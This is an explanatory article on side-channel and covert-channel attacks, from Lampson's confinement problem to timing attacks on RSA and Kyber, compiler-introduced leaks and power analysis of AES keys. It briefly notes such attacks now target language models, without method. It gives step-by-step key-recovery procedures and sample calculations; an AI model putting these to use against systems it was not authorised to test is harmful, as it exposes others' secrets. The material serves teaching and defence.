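# Side-channel attacks: how permitted outputs reveal protected information

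## What access control does not cover

In a side-channel attack, an attacker learns a secret without breaking the rule that forbids reading it. He observes something the system lets him observe, such as how long a reply takes or how much electricity a chip draws, and works out the secret from that. Researchers have recovered encryption keys from response times, power use and the state of a processor's cache, and individual people's records from statistical summaries. More recently, they have applied the method to language models, the programs behind chatbots, where the secret may be another user's prompt or part of the model itself.

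The rule that a side-channel attack leaves intact is usually a form of access control, which determines who may read, change or run an object. An operating system typically keeps a list of who may open each file and what each user may do with it, and checks every request against that list. *Data Security*, a 1979 paper by Denning and Denning, surveys these mechanisms and describes their limits. If Jones may read a file and Smith may not, Jones can still make a copy, perhaps in code, and give it to Smith. Denning and Denning did not consider this a defect. They wrote that access controls govern stored objects but "not what happens to the information contained in these objects".

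They therefore treated two further kinds of safeguard separately. Flow controls restrict the movement of values from one object to another, and inference controls try to stop people from deducing confidential values from statistical summaries. Flow is hard to control because a program can reveal a value without copying it. In the statement "if x = 0 then y := 0 else y := 1", where x is either 0 or 1, no instruction copies x into y, yet y ends up equal to x. Similarly, if a program prints "done" when x is 0 and loops forever otherwise, anyone who sees the word learns that x is 0, and anyone who waits long enough without seeing it has evidence that x is not 0.

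A system can leak protected information even when its access rules have been mathematically proved to hold. Millen's 1999 paper *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* describes a meeting at the research organisation MITRE about an experimental operating-system kernel for classified data. Millen had just proved that the kernel satisfied the Bell–LaPadula model, a formal rule that stops a program from reading above its clearance or writing below it. The kernel's designer then explained that a highly classified program could signal to a less classified one by using up the disk quota, which the second program could detect. Millen wrote that access control models of that period did not account for such channels.

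### Lampson's confinement problem

The idea goes back to Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). Lampson imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program, which he called the service, and must give it confidential data as input, as with a tax calculator. Access control can keep the service away from all the customer's other files, but the service already holds the confidential data, and the customer wants to be sure that it cannot pass that data to the program's owner. The customer can complain about wrong outputs, but he will generally see no sign of a leak.

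Lampson then listed ways the service could leak the data. It could keep the data until its owner next called it, write the data to a file in the owner's directory, or send the owner a message. A less obvious route uses file locks. Many systems stop one program from writing to a file while another is reading it, so a program can tell whether another has the file open by trying to open it. Each attempt reveals one bit, a yes or a no. With three such files (one for the data and two to keep sender and receiver in step), the service can transmit a stream of bits without writing anything.

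Lampson's two most influential examples use no storage. The first is the bill for the service. The service's owner must get a copy, and the service can encode information in the amount. A bill that can take any of 1,024 different amounts carries up to 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Lampson thought that a suitably restricted form of bill would limit the loss to "a few bits or tens of bits", and that reducing it to zero would take far stronger measures. The second example is the load on the system. The service can alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, and a program the owner is running on the same machine can detect the resulting changes in its own speed. Other users disturb this signal, but Lampson pointed out that the owner can use an error-correcting code to get the message through as long as the effect is not zero, although this may take a long time.

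He sorted these routes into three classes:

- Storage channels are places that the service can write and an outsider can read, whether at once or later. The file locks belong here.
- Legitimate channels are outputs that the service has a proper reason to produce, such as the bill.
- Covert channels are effects that nobody intended for carrying information at all, such as the load on the system.

Lampson thought storage channels were fairly straightforward to block once the designer had found all the storage, which he considered the main difficulty. For example, if someone wants to write to a file that a confined program is reading, the system can give the program a private copy, and the writer learns nothing. For legitimate and covert channels, he proposed that the caller must determine everything the confined program puts into them, a principle he called "masking". The customer fixes the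 bill in advance, and the service may decline the job, much as a supplier may decline a purchase order. The customer also sets how much load the service will appear to create, and the operating system enforces that level by slowing the program down or generating unnecessary disk traffic. Cryptographers now use "masking" for a different technique, splitting a secret value into random shares so that no single share reveals it.

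Lampson warned that enforcement might take substantial resources. A customer willing to tolerate some leakage could use fewer by limiting the capacity of the covert channels, meaning how many bits per second could get out. He acknowledged that his argument rested on a list of examples, and wrote that a rigorous way to find every channel was unlikely to exist in a system of even moderate complexity.

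### The price of closing a channel

Steven Lipner's 1975 reply to Lampson, *A Comment on the Confinement Problem*, examined how far existing models of confidentiality and access control could close Lampson's channels, and singled out time as a difficult problem. According to Purdue University's lecture slides *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels*, Lipner considered giving every program a virtual clock that advanced only with that program's own activity, so that it could not notice when another program slowed it down. The weakness is that a person at a terminal has a sense of time from outside the system. Lipner concluded that designers could close the storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert channel "seems to impose a direct and unreasonable performance penalty" (quoted in Portland State University, 2007). He thought it might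 be impossible where programs share physical hardware.

Denning and Denning came to much the same view four years later. The only technical solution they knew of required the owner of a job to declare in advance what resources it would use and how long it would take. The system then reserved those resources and returned the results at exactly the declared time, whether or not the job had finished. An observer could still learn whether it had finished, and they judged that the scheme could be prohibitively expensive.

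Limiting a channel has turned out to be less demanding than closing it. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, written for the US National Computer Security Center, described a technique called "fuzzy time", which randomises the relation between the clock that programs see and the real one. It reduced performance on a VAX computer by about 5 to 6 per cent. Fuzzy time makes a timing channel slower and noisier without removing it, so it does not refute Lipner, but it does show that Lampson's less demanding alternative was practical. Complete closure remained rare. Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, called for fundamental changes to how systems that hold data at several levels of classification are designed. Millen recalled their idea for sharing data from a disk server with no covert channels, and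 added that nobody ever built it.

The official American criteria suggested eliminating channels faster than 0.1 bits per second where possible, limiting those that remained to 1 bit per second, and ignoring any slower than 0.1. Gligor doubted that fixed limits made sense and gave two examples. In the first, a system stores up to 10,000 satellite pictures of about two million bits each. A channel of 10,000 bits per second, far above the suggested limit, needs about 200 seconds to leak one picture, so it leaks less than 0.2 per cent of the archive in an hour. In the second, a system generates 64-bit encryption keys that stay in use for an eight-hour session. A channel of only 0.1 bits per second leaks a whole key in under 11 minutes. The tolerable rate depends on how long the secret is and how long it stays valuable, and many of the most valuable secrets are short.

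### Covert channels and side channels

In Lampson's scenario, the service is deliberately written to leak information. It selects what to send, and its owner has arranged beforehand how to read the signal. Lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin give a short example with two virtual machines sharing one processor. The first machine sends a 0 by giving up the processor immediately, or a 1 by using its whole time slice. The second machine reads the bit by measuring how soon it gets its own turn.

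Suppose the first machine runs a program that was not written to leak information but takes longer when a bit of an encryption key is 1. The same measurement by the second machine reveals the bit through the same physical path, although nobody is sending it. Security researchers call the path a covert channel when a cooperating program uses it to send information out, and a side channel when a system that is not cooperating with the attacker reveals a secret through what the attacker can observe. Lampson had no separate name for side channels, and he used "covert channel" more narrowly than researchers do today. Millen noted that the term had since come to include storage channels, while specialists had reclassified the "legitimate" channels as information hiding, which means concealing a message inside permitted content.

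Unlike a side-channel attack, a covert channel needs a cooperating sender, so its user must first get a hostile program onto the machine. According to Millen, that program must then find the sensitive data, encode it, and leak it slowly to a receiver running at the same time, without setting off alarms. A side-channel attacker can skip these steps but cannot choose how the data is encoded. A hostile program can exaggerate a signal or repeat it until it gets through, whereas a side-channel attacker has to work with whatever variation a legitimate program's design produces.

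Shared equipment gives programs many ways to pass information to each other. Multicians, a website of recollections by people who worked on the time-sharing system Multics, describes a demonstration that used page faults, the delays that occur when a program needs data that is not in main memory. An experimenter typed "trojan horse" into one process, and a second process printed it a little later, with an occasional stray X. The writer eventually concluded that any resource programs share dynamically is a channel, because a program can observe when another program's activity makes it wait.

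### The answer and its by-products

Lampson's phrase "legitimate channel" obscures the distinction between a system's answer, which is the output it exists to deliver, and the by-products of its normal operation, such as the time it took, the power it drew, the length of the encrypted message that carried the answer, and the charge on the account. An outsider may be allowed to observe both, and both may depend on a secret. The distinction matters for side channels because a designer can often remove a by-product's dependence on the secret without making the service less useful. When the answer itself depends on the secret, as a count of hospital patients depends on the patients' records, removing the dependence altogether would remove the service.

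With either kind of output, a side-channel attack has four parts: a secret; an operation that the attacker is allowed to perform or watch someone else perform; an observation that varies with the secret; and a decoder, a person or program that uses the relationship between the two to infer the secret. People tend to overlook the decoder. A reply time of 3.1 milliseconds is useless to someone who doesn't know what makes replies slow, so an attacker usually starts by studying the system's source code or practising on a copy where he can set the secret.

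Denning and Denning gave an example in which all four parts are easy to see. A program reads a confidential number, subtracts 1 from it repeatedly until it reaches zero, and stops. The number is the secret, running the program is the permitted operation, and the running time is the observation. The decoder divides the running time by the duration of one subtraction to recover the number.

### A password checked letter by letter

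A password of eight lower-case letters has 26⁸ possible values, about 209 billion. Suppose a login program compares a guess with the stored password one letter at a time and rejects the guess at the first letter that differs. This is a natural way to write the check, and it always gives the correct answer. An attacker who sees only "accepted" or "rejected" may have to try all 209 billion values.

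If the attacker can also time the reply, and each matching letter delays it slightly, he needs far fewer guesses. He submits 26 guesses that differ in their first letter. Twenty-five fail at the first comparison. The other goes on to the second comparison, so its rejection comes slightly later and he learns the first letter. He keeps that letter and finds the next ones the same way. He doesn't need timing for the eighth letter, because the right guess logs him in. Eight letters with at most 26 guesses each take at most 208 guesses. He never reads the password file, and he sends only requests that anyone is allowed to send.

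In this example, the secret is the password, the permitted operation is submitting a guess, and the observation is how long the reply takes. The decoder works because the comparison stops at the first mismatch. If the program instead compares all eight letters before replying, it gives the same answers, but the reply time no longer depends on how many letters were right.

This kind of loss can be measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss, and each further bit doubles the number of equally likely possibilities, so a secret with N equally likely values holds log₂ N bits. A random lower-case letter holds about 4.7 bits and the whole password about 37.6. Once the attacker has the first letter, 26⁷ possibilities remain, roughly 8 billion, and his uncertainty has dropped to 32.9 bits. Leakage is this reduction in uncertainty. There are several formal measures of it, which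 can rank two systems differently.

A first guess that returns only "accepted" or "rejected" reveals, on average, less than a billionth of a bit, because the attacker was already almost certain it would be rejected. If the attacker also gets an exact timing, the same guess reveals about a quarter of a bit.

### Why noise only delays the attacker

Real timings are never exact. Other programs interrupt the processor and networks add delays, and this noise may be much larger than the time it takes to compare one more letter. The noise protects the password only against an attacker who cannot repeat the measurements.

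Suppose that wrong and right letters produce average reply times that differ by an amount D, and that individual timings scatter around their average with a standard deviation of s. When the attacker sends the same guess n times and takes the mean, the random errors partly cancel, and the scatter of the mean shrinks to s/√n. He can start to tell the two cases apart when that scatter has fallen to about the size of D. Setting s/√n equal to D and solving for n gives

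n ≈ (s/D)²

so the number of measurements is on the order of (s/D)². If a further comparison adds 0.1 microseconds and the noise has a standard deviation of 10 microseconds, the ratio is 100 and he needs something like 10,000 timings per guess. For a comfortable margin against error he might take thirty times as many. For all 208 guesses that comes to about 62 million requests, which is a lot of traffic and still more than 3,000 times fewer than 209 billion.

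Doubling the noise quadruples the number of measurements an attacker needs, and so does halving the difference they are trying to detect. Either may be enough protection if the secret changes often or the system limits the number of requests. But unless the difference is exactly zero, averaging some finite number of measurements will reveal it, much as Lampson said of the load on a shared machine. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent from one measurement to the next. Slow drift, such as a network growing busier through the afternoon, does not cancel in the same way, so attackers commonly interleave the guesses they want to compare so that the drift affects all of them alike.

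### Terms for language models

A language model is a program that continues a piece of text. It handles text as tokens, each a common word or a fragment of one. At each step, it uses the tokens so far to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary that could come next. A formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of roughly 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step.

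The logits depend on the model's parameters, or weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer sets by training the model on huge quantities of text. Companies that regard the weights as a trade secret keep them on their own servers and sell access through an API, an interface that takes a customer's prompt and returns the model's text. Some APIs have also returned probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens. The access rule covers only the weights, and customers may read everything the API returns.

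## Response times that reveal an RSA key

RSA, published in 1977, is an encryption method that lets anyone send a server a message that only the server can decrypt. The server publishes a modulus n and an exponent e, and keeps a second exponent d secret. A sender encrypts a message, written as a number m, by computing mᵉ mod n, the remainder after dividing mᵉ by n. The server recovers m by raising that result to the power d and again taking the remainder. The modulus is the product of two large prime numbers, p and q, which must also stay secret because anyone who knows them can calculate d.

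A toy key has n = 33 (3 × 11), e = 17 and d = 13. The message 4 becomes 4¹⁷ mod 33, which is 16, and the server decrypts it by computing 16¹³ mod 33, which is 4. Real secret exponents are typically hundreds of digits long, so the server can't simply multiply the input by itself d times. The simplest practical method is square-and-multiply. The program reads the exponent in binary from the left, multiplies its running result by the input y whenever it meets a 1, and squares the result before moving to the next bit. The number 13 is 1101 in binary, so the calculation of y¹³ goes as follows:

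| Bit | After multiplying by y (only if the bit is 1) | After squaring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | y | y² |
| 1 | y³ | y⁶ |
| 0 | y⁶ (no multiplication) | y¹² |
| 1 | y¹³ | finished |

The program takes the remainder modulo n after every step, which keeps the numbers small.

Each 1 in the exponent requires a multiplication that a 0 does not, so the total time reveals roughly how many 1s the exponent contains. That is little help to an attacker, because an enormous number of exponents contain the same number of 1s. But the time for each multiplication also varies, because taking the remainder may require an extra subtraction for some pairs of numbers. The total time therefore depends on the input as well as the exponent.

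The cryptographer Paul Kocher reported in December 1995, in a mailing-list message headed *Announce*, that an attacker could use differences in response time to find secret keys. He published the method the following year in *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*. He timed a million modular multiplications on a 120 MHz Pentium and found that they took 1,167.8 microseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 12 microseconds, or about 1 per cent. That much variation is enough to reveal the whole secret exponent.

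### Guessing the exponent one bit at a time

Kocher's attacker needs a set of inputs, the time the server took to process each one, and knowledge of how the server's software works. He does not have to choose the inputs, so he may be able to collect both the inputs and the times by eavesdropping. The attack requires the server to use the same secret exponent each time.

Kocher began with an extreme case in which a multiplication is normally very fast but, for a few pairs of numbers, takes longer than an entire normal decryption. An attacker who knows the first few bits of the exponent can repeat the server's calculation up to that point and find inputs for which the next multiplication, if performed, would be slow. If the server answers any of those inputs quickly, it skipped the multiplication, so the next bit is 0.

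Real differences are much smaller, so the attacker has to look for them statistically:

1. For each recorded input, he runs the iterations for the bits he already knows and arrives at the same intermediate number as the server.
2. He guesses the next bit and calculates how long the next iteration would take if the guess were right.
3. He subtracts the time of all the iterations he has simulated from the server's total time.
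4. He repeats this for the other value of the bit and compares how widely the remainders scatter across all the inputs. The guess that leaves the smaller scatter is probably right.

He then moves on to the following bit, using the same set of timings.

This works because the variances (squared standard deviations) of independent quantities add up, even when one quantity is subtracted from another. Suppose the calculation has w iterations, each iteration's time has a variance of one unit, and measurement error is negligible. The total times then have a variance of w units. If the attacker simulates one iteration correctly, subtracting its time removes that iteration's contribution and leaves w − 1 units. If he guesses wrongly, he subtracts the time of a calculation the server never did. The real iteration still contributes its unit and the subtraction adds about one more, so the variance rises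 to about w + 1.

More generally, suppose he has guessed b bits and only the first c are right. The w − b iterations that he has not yet simulated contribute one unit each, and the b − c that he has simulated wrongly contribute about two each:

variance ≈ (w − b) + 2(b − c)

(Kocher's paper prints 2c as the last term, apparently a slip, because his next formula uses 2(b − c).)

With 100 iterations, a correct first guess leaves 99 units of variance and a wrong one leaves 101. The gap grows if the attacker continues after a mistake. Ten correct guesses leave 90 units, but if the first of the ten was wrong, about 110 remain. A wrong bit gives him a wrong intermediate number, and every later simulation starts from it, so none of his later guesses reduces the variance. When he sees that the variance isn't falling, he knows to go back. Kocher suggested keeping a ranked list of candidate exponents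 and always extending the most likely one, which takes more computing but needs fewer timings.

He also estimated how many timings the attack needs. With j of them, the probability that the right guess leaves less variance than a given wrong one is about

Φ(√(j(b − c) / 2(w − b)))

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. The iterations still to be simulated act as noise, so the number of timings grows in proportion to the length of the exponent, and the first bits are the hardest to find.

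Kocher tested the formula on RSAREF, a cryptographic library that handles two exponent bits per iteration. For 250 timings and 127 iterations, the formula predicts that a correct guess will beat an incorrect one 84 per cent of the time. He reported that it did so in 2,168 of 2,450 comparisons, or 88.5 per cent. For 2,500 timings, the formula predicts about 99.9 per cent. The test used accurate timings to check single guesses on Diffie–Hellman, another scheme that raises numbers to a secret exponent, so it did not show that anyone could take a key from a busy server over a network.

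### Half a mile and three routers

Until 2003, researchers had applied timing attacks only to smart cards and similar devices. *Remote Timing Attacks are Practical* (Brumley and Boneh, 2003) gives two reasons why people generally thought web servers were safe. They expected other programs running on the server to hide small differences in decryption time. Server software also commonly used a shortcut that defeats Kocher's attack. It does one exponentiation modulo p and another modulo q and combines the results, which can be up to four times faster than working modulo n. An attacker who doesn't know p or q can't reproduce the intermediate numbers, so he can't simulate the decryption as Kocher's attack requires.

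Brumley and Boneh attacked the shortcut. It makes the server calculate directly with q, so the decryption time changes abruptly when the input passes a multiple of q. They found two causes in OpenSSL, the most widely used open-source library for secure web connections. Its method of taking remainders sometimes needed an extra subtraction, which became more frequent as the input approached q from below and suddenly rarer once the input passed it. OpenSSL also multiplied numbers of equal length with a fast routine and numbers of unequal length with a slower one. An input just above q leaves a small remainder, so the server used the slower routine more often. The two effects change the decryption time in opposite directions but rarely cancel completely, and the attack uses only the size of the difference.

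The attack finds q by binary search. Suppose q is 11, or 1011 in binary, and the attacker knows only that it has four bits and begins with 1. He compares the decryption times for the inputs 8 (1000) and 12 (1100). Since q lies between them, the times differ markedly, and he learns that the second bit is 0. If both inputs had been below q, the times would have been similar and the bit would have been 1.

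One such comparison is too weak to rely on, so Brumley and Boneh timed 400 neighbouring values for each of the two inputs, repeating each measurement seven times. This takes 5,600 queries per bit. For a 1,024-bit key, q has 512 bits, but the attacker needs only the first 256 because a known algorithm can calculate the rest. The total is 1,433,600 queries, and a typical attack took about two hours. The attacker then divides n by q to get p and calculates the secret exponent.

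The attack succeeded against an Apache web server in another building about half a mile away, with three routers and several switches in between. The attacking computer sent each chosen number in place of the encrypted message that a browser sends when it opens a secure connection. The server decrypted the number and returned an error because the result was not a properly formatted message. The attacker needed to measure only the time until the error arrived. Repeating the measurements removed most of the network noise, as expected from the averaging rule.

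Delays vary less on a university network than on the open internet, and Brumley and Boneh estimated that the attack would work where they varied by less than a millisecond. They found it hard to predict how vulnerable a particular program would be. Adding six do-nothing instructions before the timed code reversed the sign of the time difference for one bit of q. The attack recovered the key from a copy of OpenSSL compiled for debugging in fewer than 359,000 queries. A developer who finds no leak in one version of a program therefore can't assume that the next version will be safe.

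### Hiding the input

Both attacks require the attacker to know which number the server is raising to the secret power. Blinding, which Kocher proposed in his original paper, hides that number. Before decrypting y, the server picks a random number r and multiplies y by rᵉ. It then raises the product to the power d, which gives r × m because raising r to e and then to d returns r. Finally, it divides by r to get m.

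With the toy key, suppose the server receives 16 and picks r = 5. It computes 5¹⁷ × 16 mod 33, which is 26, and decrypts that number instead of 16. The result is 20, and dividing by 5 gives the message, 4. The attacker knows he sent 16, but he doesn't know that the server decrypted 26, and next time it will decrypt a different number. The decryption time still varies, but he can't relate the variation to anything he knows.

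Brumley and Boneh estimated that blinding reduces performance by 2 to 10 per cent. OpenSSL already offered blinding as an option when they attacked it, but Apache's security module did not turn it on. OpenSSL turned blinding on by default from version 0.9.7b, and their attack failed against that version.

Kocher pointed out that blinding does not guarantee security. The average decryption time still reveals roughly how many 1s the exponent contains, and a maliciously designed program could leak more through its timings. The server's final step, removing r, produces the true message, so any variation in how long that step takes depends on the message, which the attacker may want to know.

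In *Everlasting ROBOT*, Kario (2023) found this leak in several libraries in everyday use and named the resulting attack Marvin. OpenSSL and NSS, the library in the Firefox browser, stored large numbers as lists of machine words and dropped any zeros at the front. A decrypted message that began with enough zeros was therefore quicker to process. In OpenSSL the difference was just under 30 nanoseconds in a typical response of 381 microseconds, less than one part in ten thousand. Kario measured it on a machine he had carefully tuned to reduce noise.

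Such a small difference is useful because of an attack that Daniel Bleichenbacher published in 1998. An old but still common format for RSA messages requires the first two bytes to be 0 and 2. An attacker who has recorded an encrypted message can multiply it by sᵉ, for any chosen s, which multiplies the hidden message by s without revealing it. If the attacker can tell from the response time whether the product starts with 0 and 2, each product that does narrows the range in which the original message must lie, until only one message is left.

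Kario carried this out against pyca/cryptography, a Python library built on OpenSSL, in a little under four hours. The leak was far larger there, about 7.5 microseconds, because the library treated a badly formatted message as an error and a correctly formatted one as a normal result. Marvin lets an attacker decrypt a recorded message or forge a signature, but not recover the key. OpenSSL released a fix for its own flaw in February 2023. Red Hat, Kario's employer, says it has since found many other vulnerable implementations, and that most affected applications that use OpenSSL have received only workarounds. Kario recommended abandoning the old message format. For software that must keep RSA decryption, he advised writing the step that removes r so that its duration does not depend on the message.

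### Constant-time code

Programmers call this constant-time code. *Let's DOIT* (Arranz-Olmos, Barthe and colleagues, 2025) gives the three usual rules for writing it. The code never chooses between branches based on a secret, never uses a secret to decide which memory location to access, and avoids arithmetic on secrets with instructions whose duration varies. The second rule exists because the processor's cache makes some memory locations faster to read than others.

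A programmer can follow the first rule by replacing a choice with arithmetic. Suppose a program must keep x if a secret bit is 1 and y if it is 0. It turns the bit into a selector, a string of all 1s or all 0s, and computes (x AND selector) OR (y AND NOT selector). The program runs the same instructions either way. In square-and-multiply, the program can do the multiplication for every bit and use a selector to keep or discard the result. Kocher warned that this is not enough, because the squarings and later iterations still take different times for different numbers. The multiplication routine must also take a fixed amount of time.

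These rules apply to source code, but the processor runs the compiler's output. An ordinary compiler may change a program in any way that preserves its results, which do not include running time. If it recognises the selector arithmetic as a choice between two values, it may restore the branch because a branch is faster.

Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Bad*, measured how often compilers introduce such leaks. They compiled eight cryptographic libraries for six types of processor with many versions of two common compilers, ran the programs with different keys, and compared the instructions executed and the memory addresses used. The compiler had introduced a branch that depended on the key in 7.5 per cent of the 5,716 compiled programs, and a memory access that depended on the key in 6.4 per cent. One affected library was HACL*, whose developers had proved mathematically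 that its source code had no such leaks. Some of the leaks may be impossible to exploit, and mainstream processors were less affected. However, the method can find leaks but cannot rule them out, and the researchers did not look for instructions whose duration varies. Geimer and Maurice (2025), in *Fun with flags*, have since examined which compiler optimisations cause the leaks, so that developers can disable them.

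A well-documented case of variable-duration instructions comes from Kyber, a method of agreeing on encryption keys designed to resist quantum computers. The US standards agency NIST has standardised it as ML-KEM. The official reference code had no branches or memory accesses that depended on secrets, but it divided secret-dependent numbers by 3,329, and division takes longer for some numbers than for others. Compilers usually replace division by a fixed number with a faster multiplication. However, Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues (2025) found in *KyberSlash* that the compiler gcc generally keeps the division when a developer asks for a small program rather than a fast one, as developers for small devices often do.

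A Kyber512 secret key consists of whole numbers between −3 and 3. The attacker sends specially constructed messages that make one division depend on one of these numbers. In one example, the input to the calculation is 3,321 if the secret number is 3, and between 64 and 424 otherwise. On a Raspberry Pi 2, the division takes about 20 processor cycles longer in the first case. Other messages distinguish the remaining possible values, and the attacker repeats the process for each number in the key.

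Bernstein and colleagues recovered the key in all ten attempts, each taking roughly two to four hours, with the attacking program running on the same processor. A second division in the same code allowed an attack on a small microcontroller, the Arm Cortex-M4, that took about four minutes and also succeeded in all ten attempts. Those attempts used cycle counts from the chip, but the attack also worked when a separate device did the timing. The maintainers of the affected libraries patched them quickly. *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (2025) reports that the same kind of division had caused an exploitable flaw in HQC, another post-quantum scheme.

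Kocher's paper had listed compiler optimisations and variable-time division as sources of leaks. They are hard to avoid because the third rule requires a programmer to know how every instruction behaves on every processor that will run the code. On some small processors, even multiplication takes a variable time. Code that obeys all three rules can still leak on processors that adjust their clock speed to their power consumption, as the Hertzbleed attack showed.

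One response is to check the compiled program instead of the source. *FreeSBee* (2026), which describes a compiler designed to produce constant-time code, uses a timing analyser to compare the program's best-case and worst-case running times, and a statistical test to check real measurements for variation related to secrets. Such checks cover only the code they are applied to. In *SoK* (2026), Billy Bob Brumley, who is not the Brumley of the 2003 attack, examined the steps around the cryptographic calculation. He found a timing signal when OpenSSL and BoringSSL, Google's version of OpenSSL, load a private key from storage. Both accept keys of non-standard length, and the length affects the loading time. The signal per measurement was several orders of magnitude stronger in BoringSSL, although its developers set themselves the stricter security standard.

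## Power use that reveals an AES key

A chip represents data as electric charge, and changing a wire from 0 to 1 or back moves charge. The current a chip draws therefore depends partly on how many wires are changing. Suppose an 8-bit register, a small store inside the processor, holds 00001111. Overwriting it with 00001110 changes one bit, while overwriting it with 11110000 changes all eight and takes more power. The number of changed bits is the Hamming distance between the two values. On many chips, the number of 1s in a value, its Hamming weight, is also a fair predictor of the power it takes to handle that value.

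AES has been the US government's standard cipher since 2001, and its shortest key has 128 bits. A bank card holding an AES key is a typical target for power analysis. The cardholder is not allowed to read the key, but he supplies the card's power and can measure how much it uses.

### Reading one trace and averaging many

In *Differential Power Analysis* (1999), Kocher, Jaffe and Jun put a small resistor in a smart card's power line and recorded the voltage across it while the card encrypted data. They called each recording a trace. A one-millisecond operation sampled five million times a second gives a trace of 5,000 points, and equipment that could sample four times faster cost less than $400.

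An attacker can learn something about a calculation by looking at a single trace, a record of the device's power use over time. The 1999 paper "Differential Power Analysis" calls this simple power analysis. Its trace of a smart card running DES, the standard cipher before AES, shows all 16 rounds of the calculation, and a closer view shows the card rotating part of the key once in round 2 and twice in round 3. Square-and-multiply, a method of exponentiation used in RSA, is especially vulnerable because an attacker who can tell a multiplication from a squaring can read the secret exponent from left to right.

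Constant-time code removes most of these visible patterns, but its instructions still process different data. In lecture slides from Graz University of Technology, Nagpal (2024) lists power analysis as the attack that constant-time code does not prevent.

The effect of the data is usually too small to see in one trace. Kocher and colleagues measured a single bit's effect at about 40 microamps, several times smaller than the normal scatter at that point in the trace. To detect it, they tried each guess at six bits of a DES key. For each guess, they predicted one bit inside the calculation for every recorded message, sorted the traces into two groups by that prediction, and subtracted one group's average from the other's. A wrong guess sorts the traces almost at random, so the difference shrinks towards zero as traces accumulate. The right guess leaves a spike wherever the card handled the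 predicted bit. The spike was clear with 1,000 traces.

Repeating this for each of the eight lookup tables in a DES round gives 48 of the key's 56 bits, and the attacker can find the other eight by trying all 256 possibilities. Kocher and colleagues called the method differential power analysis and said they had used power analysis to extract keys from almost 50 products.

### One byte of the key

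Brier, Clavier and Olivier refined the method in 2004. Their version, correlation power analysis, predicts how much power the chip will draw, whereas the earlier method sorts traces by one bit.

AES begins by combining each of the 16 input bytes with one byte of the key. The operation is XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. AES then looks the result up in the S-box, a public table of 256 entries. For an input byte p and a key byte k, the chip calculates

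s = S(p XOR k)

The attacker knows p and the table but not k. He proceeds as follows:

1. He has the device encrypt many random inputs and records a trace for each.
2. For each of the 256 possible values of k, he calculates what s would have been for every input.
3. He counts the 1s in each s and uses the count as his predicted power level.
4. He calculates the correlation between the predictions and the measurements, which is 1 if they rise and fall exactly together and about 0 if they are unrelated. The guess with the highest correlation is probably right.

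The table shows five invented measurements from a chip whose key byte is 5. The chip draws 20 units of power, plus about one more unit for each bit of s that is 1. The predictions are calculated using the real AES S-box.

| Input byte | Measured power | Predicted number of 1s if k = 5 | Predicted number of 1s if k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 21.3 | 1 | 5 |
| 9 | 26.6 | 7 | 5 |
| 13 | 22.4 | 2 | 4 |
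| 5 | 23.8 | 4 | 6 |
| 7 | 26.1 | 6 | 5 |

The correlation is 0.996 for the correct guess and 0.22 for the wrong one. Five traces would not be enough in practice, because some of the other 254 guesses could fit so few measurements by chance. The attacker also doesn't know when the chip handles s, so he repeats the calculation for every point in the trace. A peak in the correlation reveals both the key byte and when the chip used it.

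The S-box makes the correct key guess easier for the attacker to identify. Its designers made it irregular to protect AES against mathematical attacks, so changing one input bit typically changes about half the output bits. A guess that is wrong by a single bit therefore gives very different predictions. If the attacker predicted p XOR k instead of the S-box output, the predictions from such a guess would have a correlation of 0.75 with the right ones, and he would need more traces to tell the two apart.

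A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which is far too many to try. But each S-box lookup in the first round depends on only one key byte, so the attacker can find the 16 bytes separately, testing 256 values for each, or 4,096 in total. He can use the same traces for every test, since each trace covers all 16 lookups. With 5,000 points per trace, that makes about 20 million correlations, which an ordinary computer can easily calculate. The later rounds of AES mix the key bytes together, which protects the key from attackers who see only inputs and outputs, but this attacker measures the chip before that mixing happens.

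### How many traces the attack needs

The cryptographer Stefan Mangard gave a widely used rule of thumb. If the correct guess has a true correlation of ρ with the measurements, the attacker needs about

n ≈ 28/ρ²

traces. With n traces, the calculated correlation for a wrong guess scatters around 0 with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, and the correlation for the right guess scatters around ρ by the same amount. The difference between them has a standard deviation of √(2/n). For the right guess to beat a given wrong one 99.99 per cent of the time, ρ must be about 3.72 times that standard deviation, and 2 × 3.72² is about 28. With 255 wrong guesses, the chance that any of them wins is at most about 2.5 per cent.

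Suppose each 1 in s adds one unit of power and the noise has a standard deviation of 14 units. The number of 1s in a random byte has a standard deviation of about 1.4, which makes ρ about 0.1, so the attacker needs 2,800 traces.

Shielding the chip or adding noise only delays the attacker, as with response times. Kocher and colleagues also suggested limiting how often a device may use a key, or changing the key before an attacker can collect enough traces. In the version that Nagpal describes, the device uses each key for only two encryptions, one for the data and one to generate the next key. This works only if both ends of a conversation can change keys in step.

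### Masking

Masking splits a secret value into random shares. To mask a byte x, the chip picks a random byte r and works with two shares, r and x XOR r. Each share on its own is equally likely to be any of the 256 values, whatever x is. With three shares, the chip picks two random bytes and XORs both with x to get the third. It picks new random bytes for every encryption, so an attacker who averages the power at any one moment learns nothing about x.

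He can still learn about x by combining the moments at which the chip handles the different shares. Consider a single secret bit. A share of 0 and a share of 1 produce average power levels that differ by D, and the noise has a standard deviation of s. Without masking, the averaging rule gives about (s/D)² traces. With two shares, the attacker subtracts the average from each of the two measurements and multiplies the results. If the secret bit is 0, the shares are equal and the product averages D²/4. If the bit is 1, the shares differ and the product averages −D²/4. The gap between the two cases is D²/2, but multiplying two noisy measurements gives noise of about s². Putting these into the same rule gives

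n ≈ (s² ÷ D²/2)² = 4(s/D)⁴

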